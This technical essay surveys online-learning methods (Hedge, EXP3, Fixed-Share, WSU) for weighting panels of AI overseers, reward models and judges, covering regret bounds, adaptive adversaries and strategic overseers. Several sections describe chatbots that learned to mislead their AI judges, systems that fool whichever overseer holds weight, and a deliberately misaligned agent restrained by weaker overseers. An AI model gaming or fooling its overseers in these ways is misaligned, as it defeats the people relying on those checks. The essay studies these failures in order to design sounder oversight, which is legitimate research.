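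Suppose u = 0.8 for some pair. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.371 if the label favours A and ln(1 + exp(0.8)) = 1.171 if it favours B. These two losses always differ by u. If three reward models prefer A and the fourth prefers B, their losses are 0.371, 0.371, 0.371 and 1.171. Computing all four takes three more reward-model calls, but no further chatbot passes or training. Partial feedback is therefore a design choice in BayesianRouter, and the system could use Hedge.

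The calculation requires the loss from before the training step, but LASeR computes its loss afterwards. Recording the loss just before the step would avoid repeating the step for each reward model. Even then, the calculation covers only the immediate loss, not how the chatbot would have developed if it had been trained with another reward model for the whole run.

One of Wu and Lu's variants comes close to using full information. It computes the losses of all four reward models on each pair and gives the chosen model a reward of 1 if its loss is no higher than the average, and 0 otherwise. Without the prior, this raised the share of correct labels from 85.68% to 87.72%, or about 60 fewer errors. When the average covered only three randomly drawn reward models, the share was 87.38%. The chatbot trained with all four losses also scored higher on GSM8K, at 68.5% instead of 67.8%.

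These gains are encouraging evidence for Hedge, but the variant still updates its estimate only for the chosen reward model. It also uses a different reward from the standard version, so the extra information may not account for all of the improvement. Wu and Lu call the variant prohibitively expensive. That may be true for a pool of many large reward models, but the four tested here had 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

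### A low training loss can reward agreement

Training loss is convenient because it needs no reference labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy. When u is positive, the chatbot already favours A more than the reference model does, so a label for A has the lower loss, and when u is negative, a label for B has the lower loss. So on any one pair, the reward models that agree with the chatbot have the lowest loss.

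Suppose the chatbot favours the better answer on 70% of pairs, and u is either 0.8 or −0.8 on every pair. A reward model that always agrees with the chatbot has an average loss of 0.371, although it is wrong on 30% of pairs. A perfect reward model disagrees with the chatbot on those 30%, so its average loss is 0.371 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.611. Hedge would give nearly all the weight to the worse reward model, and would do so faster than a bandit method because it has more information.

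The variant with all four losses has the same property. Its reward is 0 only when the chosen reward model disagrees with the chatbot and at least one other agrees with it. It still labelled 87.72% of pairs correctly, which suggests that agreement with the chatbot was a useful guide in this case. Since u starts at 0, the chatbot's preferences relative to the reference model come from the labels it has already trained on, and most of those were right. If the reward models share a bias, the chatbot will learn it, and the training loss will then favour the reward models with the strongest bias. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a reward model and the chatbot are built from the same language model, because language models tend to prefer their own answers.

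There is some evidence that the loss also tracked quality in LASeR. On mathematics prompts from WildChat, the system used Qwen about half of the time. Qwen is well ahead of OLMo and Eurus, two of the other three models, on the reasoning part of the RewardBench leaderboard, which LASeR had no access to. On creative writing prompts, LASeR used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen, which is much weaker at chat.

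Training loss usually falls during a run, so a reward model that the learner used mostly near the end can look better than it is. Wu and Lu reduce this problem by comparing the loss on each pair with the average for its batch. The problem largely disappears under full information, because every reward model's loss is computed on the same pair at the same moment.

### When accuracy was the bandit's reward

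Nguyen and colleagues also tried basing the bandit's reward on accuracy instead of training loss. The reward was 1 if only the preferred answer in a pair was correct, −1 if only the other answer was correct, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. Average accuracy after training fell from 76.32 with training loss to 73.87, below even random choice.

This result doesn't show that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Many pairs have a reward of 0 whichever reward model labels them, because both answers are right or both are wrong. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and its two answers are independent, this happens on 58% of pairs, and on more if some questions are much easier than others. Training loss, by contrast, gives the learner a graded number for every pair. The result is also close to 73.62, the average for chatbots trained on each of the four reward models alone, which is roughly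 what one would expect if LinUCB had settled on one of them more or less at random. This result, too, came from a single run.

The experiment also left information unused, since a program could have checked all four reward models' preferences against the correct answers. The program could even have labelled the pairs without any reward model. Accuracy is therefore most useful when correct answers are available for only some of the prompts. The learner can use those prompts to set the weights and then apply the weights to the rest.

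### Weighting reference models

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, used DPO to train a small language model on human preferences, with seven possible reference models. The study compares several signals for setting the reference models' weights, which makes it useful here even though a reference model is not an overseer.

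One method used Thompson sampling to pick a reference model for each batch. The reward was 1 if the trained model's accuracy on a sample of held-out pairs improved after the training step, and 0 otherwise. This is a true bandit problem, and it was very noisy. In at least roughly 30% to 40% of batches, accuracy didn't change. The 5,000 training pairs, in batches of 50 or 25, gave the learner only 100 or 200 rounds to choose among seven options. For 100 rounds, EXP3's regret bound is 52, more than half of the maximum possible loss. The learner's final estimates had little relation to how well each reference model worked alone.

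Two other methods weighted the reference models by how strongly they distinguished between the two answers, whether or not they favoured the right one. This signal is available for every reference model in every round, but it led the methods to put most of the weight on Phi-3, which was the most overconfident and often wrong. Both did worse than Thompson sampling, which used a noisier but more relevant signal. The best method set fixed weights according to each reference model's accuracy on held-out pairs, a precise signal that was nearly as relevant.

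Even so, using a single reference model usually worked better than any weighting. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, six of the seven reference models, each used alone, beat every mixture. On UltraFeedback, a more general dataset, only the accuracy-based weights did better than the single models. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the preference labels supply most of the training signal and that the reference model mainly keeps the text coherent. If so, the choice among reference models matters less than the choice among overseers, which determines the labels. The experiments used only three to five seeds and a model with half a billion parameters.

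### Committees that vote

*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, NeurIPS 2025) presents a method for learning how to combine the votes of up to nine language models answering questions. Liu and Etesami call the feedback "full bandit feedback", but it is full information in the sense used here, because every model answers every question and the learner finds out which answers were right.

Their first method starts by giving all the models equal votes. It drops a model once the evidence shows it is less accurate than others and removing it would not hurt the vote. The second keeps every model and looks for the voting weights with the highest estimated accuracy, using optimistic estimates for each model as in UCB. Both methods are meant to match the best committee, which can be better than the best single member.

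On GSM8K, the weighted committee of nine reached 92.7%, the same as its best member, Microsoft's phi-4, scored alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the best three-model committee reached 81.0%, compared with phi-4's 78.9%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the committee of nine with learned weights reached 67.5%, below phi-4's 71.6%.

The gain on CommonsenseQA is probably too optimistic, because Liu and Etesami calculate a committee's expected accuracy with a formula that assumes independent errors. If three models are right 78.9%, 73.8% and 62.7% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 81.0% of the time, which is the reported figure. Kohli's nine judges, whose errors overlapped heavily, did much worse than independent judges would have.

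Liu and Etesami's methods did much better than the bandit methods they chose for comparison. One of these, the zooming algorithm, reached only 60.4% on GSM8K with nine models. It treats each possible set of weights as a separate option instead of estimating how accurate each model is, so its search problem is much harder than EXP3's would be with nine models. The study includes neither EXP3 nor Hedge.

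### Learning the weights beforehand

A company with enough labelled examples may not need to learn online. Jury-on-Demand, the system in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trains a separate classifier for each of ten AI judges. The classifier predicts whether that judge's score on an item will be close to the human score, using features such as the item's length, readability and topic.

In one test, the judges rated whether the documents a chatbot had retrieved supported its answers. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.68 for Jury-on-Demand, 0.65 for a fixed weighted combination of all ten judges, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average. Each figure varied by about 0.02 across ten random splits of the data. Choosing judges for each item therefore helped, but fixed weights fitted to human scores achieved most of the gain over the plain average.

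Jury-on-Demand could usefully adapt its choice of judges to the item. All three judges examined in detail became less reliable on long answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined the most, because it often rated unsupported answers as fully supported, so Jury-on-Demand chose it least often for long answers. Only some of the learned patterns carried over to new subject areas.

Wu and Lu's offline predictions helped much less on a dataset they weren't trained on. On new pairs from one of the training datasets, using the reward model predicted to be best gave 90.3% correct labels, nearly nine points more than the best fixed model. On RewardBench 2, which was not in the training data, the advantage was only 0.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with a classifier trained on fewer than 3,000 examples from the original RewardBench. Chatbots trained with its choices averaged 74.60, slightly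 less than those trained with random choices.

Online learning can correct an offline prediction that no longer fits, but the evidence for this is limited. In the replay, online learning raised the share of correct labels from 87.92% to 88.23%, a gain of nine pairs out of 2,939. The gains were larger in full training, where the GSM8K score, for instance, rose from 74.7% to 75.7%. It seems sensible for a company that already has labels to use them to set the starting weights and to keep auditing randomly chosen new items.

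### The experiment that is missing

A fair test of Hedge against a bandit method would vary only the feedback. Both methods would follow one overseer per round, with the same overseers, the same loss, and the same items in the same order. The HedgeSpec study came close to this for draft models, but the experiments with reward models and AI judges all changed something besides the feedback.

Such a test would need fewer than 12,000 stored verdicts, because Wu and Lu's replay had four reward models and 2,939 labelled pairs. An ordinary computer could then run Hedge and EXP3 on thousands of random orderings of the pairs, without further model calls or training. This would show how much full information helps on an actual panel. Repeating the test with smaller shares of the pairs audited would show how many labels each method needs.

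A second test should include training, with DPO loss as the feedback for both methods. Each run takes about six hours, so comparing Hedge with EXP3 on Nguyen and colleagues' three tasks with five seeds would take about 180 hours on their four graphics processors, plus the time to run the extra reward models for Hedge. The researchers should also record how often each method's chosen labels are correct. If Hedge reached a lower training loss than EXP3 but chose worse labels, the loss would be at fault, and giving the learner more of the same feedback would make the problem worse.

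## Do the guarantees hold when the overseen system adapts?

When developers train a chatbot on the panel's verdicts, its later answers depend on which overseers the learner followed earlier. The regret bounds for Hedge and EXP3 still apply, but they no longer show how the company would have done with a different overseer.

### Losses that react to the learner

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses in advance, so they can be arbitrarily unfavourable but don't depend on what the learner does. An adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier choices. Neither has to be hostile. A chatbot in training is an adaptive adversary, and so are users who reword their requests until an answer gets through. A chatbot that nobody retrains during the 10,000 rounds, with users who don't react, is close to oblivious. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the distinction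 matters only if the learner randomizes, because an adversary can work out a deterministic learner's choices before the run begins.

Hedge's bound of 102 holds against an adaptive adversary because its proof allows for losses that depend on the learner's current probabilities. The figure of 224 for 95% of runs also holds.

EXP3's bound is weaker when the overseen system adapts. The loss estimates are still right on average, so the learner's expected loss exceeds that of any overseer named in advance by at most 577. But the best overseer can now differ from run to run. For example, overseer A could make 1,000 fewer errors than the learner and B 1,000 more in half of the runs, with their positions reversed in the other half. The learner's average regret relative to each overseer would then be zero, but its regret relative to the better one would be 1,000 in every run. *An algorithm with nearly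 optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes this weakness and adds that the bound for EXP3.P does hold against an adaptive adversary. In the running example, that bound limits regret to 2,688 in 95% of runs.

### Two overseers and a system that follows the weights

Take a panel of two overseers, A and B, and a system that can fool one of them at a time. In each round, it fools whichever had more weight in the round before, or A if there was no difference. The fooled overseer has a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 0. For two overseers and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's best learning rate is 0.024, and the run begins like this:

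| Round | Errors so far (A, B) | More weight | Fooled | Probability that Hedge follows the fooled overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | equal | A | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | B | A | 0.494 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | B | B | 0.512 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | B | B | 0.506 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | equal | B | 0.500 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | A | A | 0.506 |

After round 6 the error counts are equal again, and the pattern repeats. After 10,000 rounds, each overseer has made 5,000 errors and Hedge has made about 5,029 in expectation. A regret of about 29 over that many rounds looks excellent.

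But if the company had followed only B, it would have made more than the 5,000 errors on B's record. B would have had all the weight, so the system would have fooled it in practically every round. The same is true of A. Hedge therefore made about half as many errors as either overseer would have made alone. The regret doesn't show this, because B's record includes thousands of answers that the system wrote to fool A.

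The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose A approves anything confidently worded, and B rejects every claim without a source. After a round in which the learner followed B, the chatbot writes careful answers, on which A errs 2% of the time and B 5%. After a round in which the learner followed A, the chatbot writes confident answers without sources, and 40% of them are wrong. A approves them all and errs on 40%, while B rejects them all and errs on 60%. Because A errs less often than B on both kinds of answer, Hedge moves its weight to A and makes about 3,950 errors, compared with 500 if the learner had followed B throughout.

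Running B on every stored answer would not have revealed this, because the chatbot wrote those answers for A, and B really is worse on them. The company needs to know B's loss on the answers the chatbot would have written for B, and nobody has those answers. To get them, the company has to follow B long enough for the chatbot to adjust, or train a second copy of the chatbot with B.

### Policy regret

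Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that takes these reactions into account. Write f(t; a₁, …, aₜ) for the loss in round t after the learner has followed overseers a₁ to aₜ. The usual regret is

Σₜ f(t; a₁, …, aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ f(t; a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a)

and policy regret is

Σₜ f(t; a₁, …, aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ f(t; a, …, a)

The usual regret compares the learner with a hypothetical learner that always follows overseer a, but it assumes the adversary still reacts to the real learner's choices. Policy regret makes the same comparison but assumes the adversary reacts to the hypothetical learner's choices instead. The two are equal against an oblivious adversary. In the two examples above, the usual regret is about 30 in both, while policy regret is about −4,970 in the first and 3,450 in the second.

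Arora and colleagues also describe how a learner could keep its regret low without learning anything useful. If it finds an action after which every loss is 1, it can repeat that action forever without adding to its regret, because all the alternatives look equally bad. A learner that drove a chatbot towards answers that no overseer can judge would have low regret for the same reason.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low regret in the usual sense. It does not in the example with the confident chatbot, where following B throughout gives a policy regret of zero but a usual regret of 300, because A would have made only 200 errors on the same answers.

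### How much the system remembers

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the adversary picks an overseer that the learner is fairly likely to follow in round 1. With eight overseers, the learner follows at least one of them in that round with probability 1/8 or more. If the learner starts with the chosen overseer, every loss from round 2 onwards is 1, and otherwise every loss is 0. The learner would have had no loss by following any other overseer throughout, so the expected policy regret is at least 1,250 in the running example and grows in proportion to T. All eight overseers have the same loss in every round, so full information doesn't help and the usual regret is zero.

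The guarantee improves if the system reacts only to the learner's last m choices. Arora and colleagues then have EXP3 choose one overseer for each block of answers, as with switching costs. After the first m rounds of a block, the system behaves as if the learner had followed that overseer from the beginning, so the average loss over the block is nearly the right one to learn from. Switching costs are also a reaction to the previous choice, and the earlier bound for them applies to policy regret, with m replacing the cost of a switch. For m = 1, the bound is again about 2,820. With m = 10 and blocks of 50, it is 6,079. With m = 100, it guarantees nothing because it is above 10,000 for every block length.

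Hedge can't simply replace EXP3 here, because rerunning the other seven overseers on a block's answers gives their losses on answers shaped by the overseer that the learner followed. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that this obstacle is fundamental by constructing a problem with two overseers that always have the same loss. That loss depends only on the learner's two previous choices, and it equals what the learner would have lost one round earlier in a hard bandit problem with switching costs. Seeing the other overseer's loss adds nothing, so full information is no better than bandit feedback in this problem.

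Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable policy regret grows with T as follows.

| What the loss depends on | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The current choice | √T | √T |
| The current choice, plus a cost for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| The current choice and at least the last two | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| All choices so far | T | T |

The 2013 proof let losses drift outside the range from 0 to 1, but Dekel and colleagues later proved the T^(2/3) rate for bandit feedback with losses within that range. The proved constant is small, and for 10,000 rounds the lower bound with full information is only about 12 errors, so the result mainly describes how regret grows in long runs.

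For a company, this makes the system's memory an important design choice. A chatbot in continuous training has no fixed limit on its memory, while an agent that adapts only within a conversation forgets everything when the conversation ends. If the company chooses one overseer per conversation for such an agent and treats each conversation as one round, nothing carries over between rounds and regret has its ordinary meaning again. With 500 conversations of 20 answers each, EXP3's regret bound is 2,580 errors. That guarantee is weak, but it compares the learner with something the company could actually have done.

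### What random choice protects

Drawing the overseer at random prevents the system from knowing which one will judge the current answer, which helps if the system can fool only a few overseers at once. Suppose that no answer fools more than j of the eight, and ignore all other errors. The eight overseers then make at most 10,000 × j errors in total, so the best makes at most 1,250 × j, and Hedge makes at most 1,250 × j + 102. For j = 1, this is 1,352 errors, even if the system knows all the weights and adapts perfectly. An equally weighted vote does better in this case, since fooling one overseer of eight never changes the outcome. If the system can fool all eight with the same answer, neither method offers any protection.

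The draw must also stay secret until the system has written its answer. But the policy regret bounds require the company to follow one overseer for a whole block, and the system can tell which one after the first few verdicts. The company therefore has to choose between keeping the draw secret and learning how the system behaves under a single overseer.

Choosing overseers at random doesn't remove the incentive to fool them either. A chatbot trained on randomly drawn verdicts is in effect trained on their weighted average. If an overseer has 60% of the weight, an answer that fools it earns the reward 60% of the time.

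### Models that learned to mislead their judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when developers train chatbots against AI judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the reference and scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used these scores to train smaller judges, some that scored immediately and others that reasoned first. These judges then supplied the reward for training three chatbots of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

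Most chatbots trained against judges that didn't reason eventually received the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b ended up falling. Larger judges only delayed this decline. Chatbots trained against the main reasoning judges also scored higher with gpt-oss-120b over time, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of these chatbots, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had raised its scores by learning to mislead the judges instead of doing what users asked. Changing the reference judge's instructions did not stop this.

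The same chatbot also misled GPT-4.1, which judged its answers on Arena-Hard. The chatbot scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another chatbot, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about as high as OpenAI's o3 on both.

Other panels might not fail together in this way. The two chatbots based on Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, and the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the chatbots got high scores only from the judges used in training. Still, the study shows that a small model can learn to mislead several judges at once, including much stronger ones. Random choice and voting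 give the least protection in that case.

Judges' accuracy on stored answers did not predict which ones would stay reliable when chatbots were trained against them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. The larger judge's score rose to 89.7 when it received grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b, but the chatbots trained against it still scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b. A learner that compared these judges on stored answers would have found little difference between them.

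These results also suggest that the memory relevant to policy regret is very long. Seven hundred training steps with batches of 1,024 produce more than 700,000 answers, so a block long enough to reveal the effect would be 70 times as long as the whole running example. A company that took its reference labels from gpt-oss-120b would have seen a reasoning judge with low losses and a chatbot that seemed to be improving, and it would have needed people to read the answers to discover otherwise.

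### When the best overseer changes

An overseer may be reliable until the chatbot learns to exploit it. Hedge reacts slowly because an overseer's weight depends on its total loss since round 1. Suppose overseer A errs on 5% of the first 5,000 answers and 45% of the next 5,000, B errs on 15% throughout, and the other six err half of the time. After the first 5,000 answers, A has made 500 fewer errors than B, and B takes another 1,667 rounds to catch up. Hedge makes about 1,550 errors in total, which is only about 50 more than B, the best single overseer, but 550 more than a learner that followed A for the first half and B for the second.

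Fixed-Share, by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth, shortens the delay. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits them with the first treatment of a best expert that changes over time. After each Hedge update, the learner takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all K overseers:

new probability = (1 − α) × Hedge's probability + α/K

An overseer's probability therefore never falls below α/K, and a few good rounds can restore it. In the example, with α = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.107, Fixed-Share makes about 1,100 errors, compared with 1,000 for the best sequence of overseers.

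Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound relative to any sequence of overseers with s changes. With the best settings, the regret is at most

√((T/2) × [(s + 1) ln K + (T − 1) h(s/(T − 1))])

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). The term with h is the price of not knowing when the changes will happen. The learner also pays something for being ready to forget, even if the best overseer never changes. For K = 8 and T = 10,000:

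| Changes the settings allow for | Bound if they all happen | Bound if none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Hedge) | 102 | 102 |
| 1 | 268 | 163 |
| 10 | 714 | 399 |
| 50 | 1,451 | 815 |

Allowing for one change seems worthwhile for a chatbot still in training, since it adds at most 61 to the bound if no change occurs. Allowing for 50 changes is harder to justify without evidence that the panel's ranking is that unstable.

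When tuned for windows of 1,000 rounds, Fixed-Share also guarantees at most 71 more errors in any such window than the best overseer in that window. Hedge has no comparable guarantee, and in the example it makes about 300 more errors than B in the 1,000 rounds after A fails.

Tracking changes is harder when labels are scarce. With 500 random audits, allowing for one change raises the bound from 456 to 1,066. EXP3.S, a bandit version, has a bound of roughly 2,500 for one change when every answer gets a label.

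The bounds for Fixed-Share hold against adaptive adversaries, but they still apply only to the answers the system actually wrote. They are also of little use when the system reacts quickly. In the first example with two overseers, the one that isn't fooled changes every three rounds. With that many changes, the bound is about 6,600, more than the 5,029 errors Hedge made.

### A limit on bad outcomes

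A company may care less about matching its best overseer than about keeping bad outcomes below a fixed rate. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a guarantee of this kind that doesn't depend on any counterfactual. Their method assumes that the agent always has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Each overseer scores every available action, and the penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the scores of the fallback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of utility − λ × penalty. After each round, the method changes λ by

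η × (loss − target rate)

A bad outcome therefore makes the agent more cautious, and a good one makes it slightly less so. Above some level of λ, the agent always chooses the fallback, so λ can't rise much further. Adding up all the changes shows that the total loss is at most

target rate × T + (safe level of λ − starting level) / η + 1

For a target of 5%, a safe level of 10, a starting level of 0 and η = 0.1, this allows 601 bad outcomes in 10,000 rounds, however the system reacts. Overman and Bayati tested the method on programming tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games where the agent could behave unethically. The measured rates were close to the targets in both.

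The guarantee does not cover how much useful work gets done, and an agent that chooses the fallback every time satisfies it. It also depends on correct labels. If an answer misleads whoever decides what counts as a bad outcome, λ falls when it should rise.

### When one error is too many

Regret counts all errors equally. An extra 102 errors in 10,000 answers are trivial when a company is screening restaurant recommendations, but even one could be fatal when it is screening an agent's commands on a hospital network.

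Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* defines when average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that developers can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. The formal goal is for the system's total performance to fall short of an aligned system's by at most order ρk√T, where ρ is the most a single decision can matter and k is the number of rounds before new data can influence the system's decisions. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If one command could destroy 1% of the total value and retraining takes 100 rounds, ρk equals the total value.

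Christiano measures each decision by its effect on the whole future, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. This measure includes later reactions, which the loss on a stored answer leaves out, but he acknowledges that nobody can compute it exactly. He also warns that low stakes don't make a system harmless, because things can get worse in thousands of small steps if people can't understand what it is doing.

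For high-stakes decisions, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with a product. It multiplies the probabilities that each decision avoids irreparable harm, which gives the chance that the whole run avoids it. If each of Hedge's 102 extra errors had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether would be 0.99^102, or about 36%.

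Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor, such as a human expert, what to do. They first prove that asking in a shrinking share of rounds isn't enough in general. In the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run, even if the mentor would always have avoided one, because it has to guess on too many kinds of input it has never asked about.

Their positive result combines Hedge with a rule for when to ask the mentor. Hedge chooses among a set of policies, which could be overseers, and learns from occasional random questions to the mentor. The learner also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the learner is about to take. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As T grows, the total added risk of catastrophe and the share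 of rounds with questions both go to zero.

The conditions are demanding. Actions that are safe for one input must be nearly as safe for similar ones, and a system that writes harmful answers resembling harmless ones would undermine this assumption. The mentor's policy must also be among those available to Hedge, so at least one overseer would have to agree with the human expert on everything.

The rates are also slow. If n numbers describe each input, the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. If the constant is 1, this is about 2,150 questions for T = 10,000 and n = 1, and about 8,030 for n = 10. With n = 10, halving the bound on the added risk would take a run about two million times longer. For a real panel, the result is more useful as a reason to send unfamiliar items to a person than for calculating how many to send.

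The 2024 guarantee also compares the learner with the mentor on the same inputs, so, like ordinary regret, it doesn't measure how the learner's actions affect later inputs. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to environments where actions have lasting and sometimes irreversible effects. They prove that both regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than T. An irreversible error early in the run could reduce the reward in every later round, so regret can stay this low only if the chance of such an error becomes small as the run gets longer.

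## Can dishonest or corrupted overseers be outweighed?

If every answer gets a correct reference label, Hedge can outweigh any number of bad overseers, because they affect its regret bound only through ln K. If seven of the eight overseers are corrupt, know the weights and coordinate their verdicts, the learner still makes at most 102 more errors in expectation than the honest overseer. With one honest overseer and a million corrupt ones, the bound is 263. The bound holds even if a corrupt overseer earns weight with correct verdicts and then uses it to push through wrong ones.

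The guarantee has limits, though. It is relative to the best overseer's reports, which may be less accurate than what that overseer knows if misreporting brings it more weight. Under bandit feedback, an attacker can add overseers faster than the learner can test them. An overseer can also be right whenever someone checks its answer but wrong on the few answers that matter.

### Overseers that misreport to gain weight

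A fixed reward model has no stake in its own weight, but the company that sells it might, if customers pay according to how often they follow it. Human reviewers may also care about their standing. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, point to weather forecasters who reported a 5% chance of rain as 25%. They did this because people dislike surprise rain, so the example shows that experts misreport, but not that they do it to gain weight.

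Suppose each overseer reports a probability that an answer is acceptable, and its loss is the squared error. An overseer that only wants a low expected loss should report what it believes. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, showed that this can change when the overseer wants weight. In a version of their example, eight overseers have equal weights, seven of them report 0, and the eighth believes that the probability is 0.5. With η = 0.5, Hedge gives the eighth overseer these weights after the round:

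| Its report | Weight if the answer is acceptable | Weight if it is not | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 17.21% | 11.20% | 14.20% |
| 0.61 | 17.92% | 10.60% | 14.26% |

If the answer is acceptable, the other seven overseers lose much of their weight, so the eighth gains a larger share of the total by being accurate in that case. It therefore does best by leaning towards "acceptable". Overseers that only approve or reject have a similar incentive. If the other seven reject an answer, the eighth gains expected weight by approving it whenever it thinks the answer has more than a 41% chance of being acceptable.

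The incentive to misreport shrinks as the learning rate falls. At η = 0.041, the best rate for 10,000 rounds in the worst case, the overseer in the table would report 0.508 instead of 0.50. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a general result of this kind, that when Hedge has regret of order √(T ln K), overseers that care about their weight in all later rounds have no reason to misreport by more than order 1/√T. A company with a low learning rate may therefore not need a special algorithm. The problem is more serious at η = 0.5, the rate that gave averaged probabilities a regret bound of 4.2.

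### Making honesty the best policy

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that an overseer cares about its weight before the learner divides by the sum of all the weights. Even under this assumption, an overseer can gain by exaggerating under Hedge. With η = 0.5, an overseer that believes 0.7 maximizes its expected weight by reporting 0.75, because the weight is an exponential function of the loss. If the learner instead multiplies the weight by 1 − η × loss, the expected weight depends only on the expected loss, and the overseer does best by reporting what it believes.

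This simple change stops working once overseers care about their share of the total. In the example with eight overseers, the eighth would still report about 0.61. Freeman and colleagues argue that the share is the right thing to look at, since doubling every overseer's weight changes nobody's influence. Their method, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), changes the probabilities directly:

p(t+1, a) = p(t, a) × (1 − η × (ℓ(t, a) − h(t)))

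where h(t) is the average loss of the panel, weighted by the current probabilities. One can read this as a bet. Each overseer stakes a fraction η of its weight and comes out ahead if its loss is below the average. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the learner never has to divide by their sum, and each overseer's new share is a linear function of its own loss. In the example, the expected share is now 13.87% for the honest report and 13.80% for 0.61.

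The regret of WSU is at most 2√(T ln K), or 288 in the running example. The bound also applies if the learner reports the weighted average of the probabilities, but Hedge's bound in that case is only 4.2. Freeman and colleagues left open whether an exactly truthful method could match bounds like Hedge's. They also ran the methods on forecasts of American football games, with 267 games in a season. WSU did about as well as the ordinary multiplicative update, and Hedge did better than both. But every method received the same honest-looking forecasts, so the test didn't measure how much misreporting would have hurt the results.

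Under WSU, honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for overseers that look one round ahead. For those that plan further, Freeman and colleagues propose a lottery called ELF-X. It draws a winner after each round, with better odds for overseers that had a lower loss, and the learner follows the overseer with the most wins so far. This makes honest reporting the best strategy however far ahead an overseer plans, but there is no proof that regret stays low, and ELF-X did worse than WSU in the football test. Freeman and colleagues expect WSU to work better in practice even with overseers that plan ahead, because such overseers gained very little by misreporting in their examples.

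The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of update. With the absolute error |q − y|, an overseer that believes 0.49 does best to report 0, and one that believes 0.51 does best to report 1. The learner then can't distinguish slight doubt from firm rejection. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm of the usual kind has vanishing regret in absolute error when regret is measured against the overseers' true beliefs. In long runs, the expected loss of their best truthful method is at most 2.62 times that of the best overseer. If that overseer would lose 500 points by reporting honestly, the learner's expected loss could reach about 1,310.

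### Truthfulness with bandit feedback

If the learner sees only the report of the overseer it follows, it can combine the WSU update with importance weighting and some random choices. Freeman and colleagues call this WSU-UX and bound its regret by 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). In the running example, this bound is 5,971, compared with 577 for EXP3. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) gives a matching lower bound for WSU-UX, so a tighter proof could not improve the T^(2/3) rate.

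The lower bound applies only to that algorithm, and Zimmert and Marinov (2024) found in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* that a small change removes the problem. A linear update reduces an overseer's weight more than Hedge would after a large estimated loss. To compensate, the modified algorithm multiplies the observed loss by 1 − η/p before dividing it by p, the probability of following that overseer. The update is still linear in the loss, so it is still truthful, and the regret falls to order √(KT ln K).

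They also give a method, LB-Prod, that needs no importance weighting. The learner takes a fraction η × loss of the weight of the overseer it followed and divides that amount among all the overseers in proportion to their squared weights. In the running example, the regret bound is about 2,510, which is less than half of the bound for WSU-UX but more than four times that for EXP3. For a small panel, then, requiring exact truthfulness under bandit feedback still means a much weaker regret guarantee.

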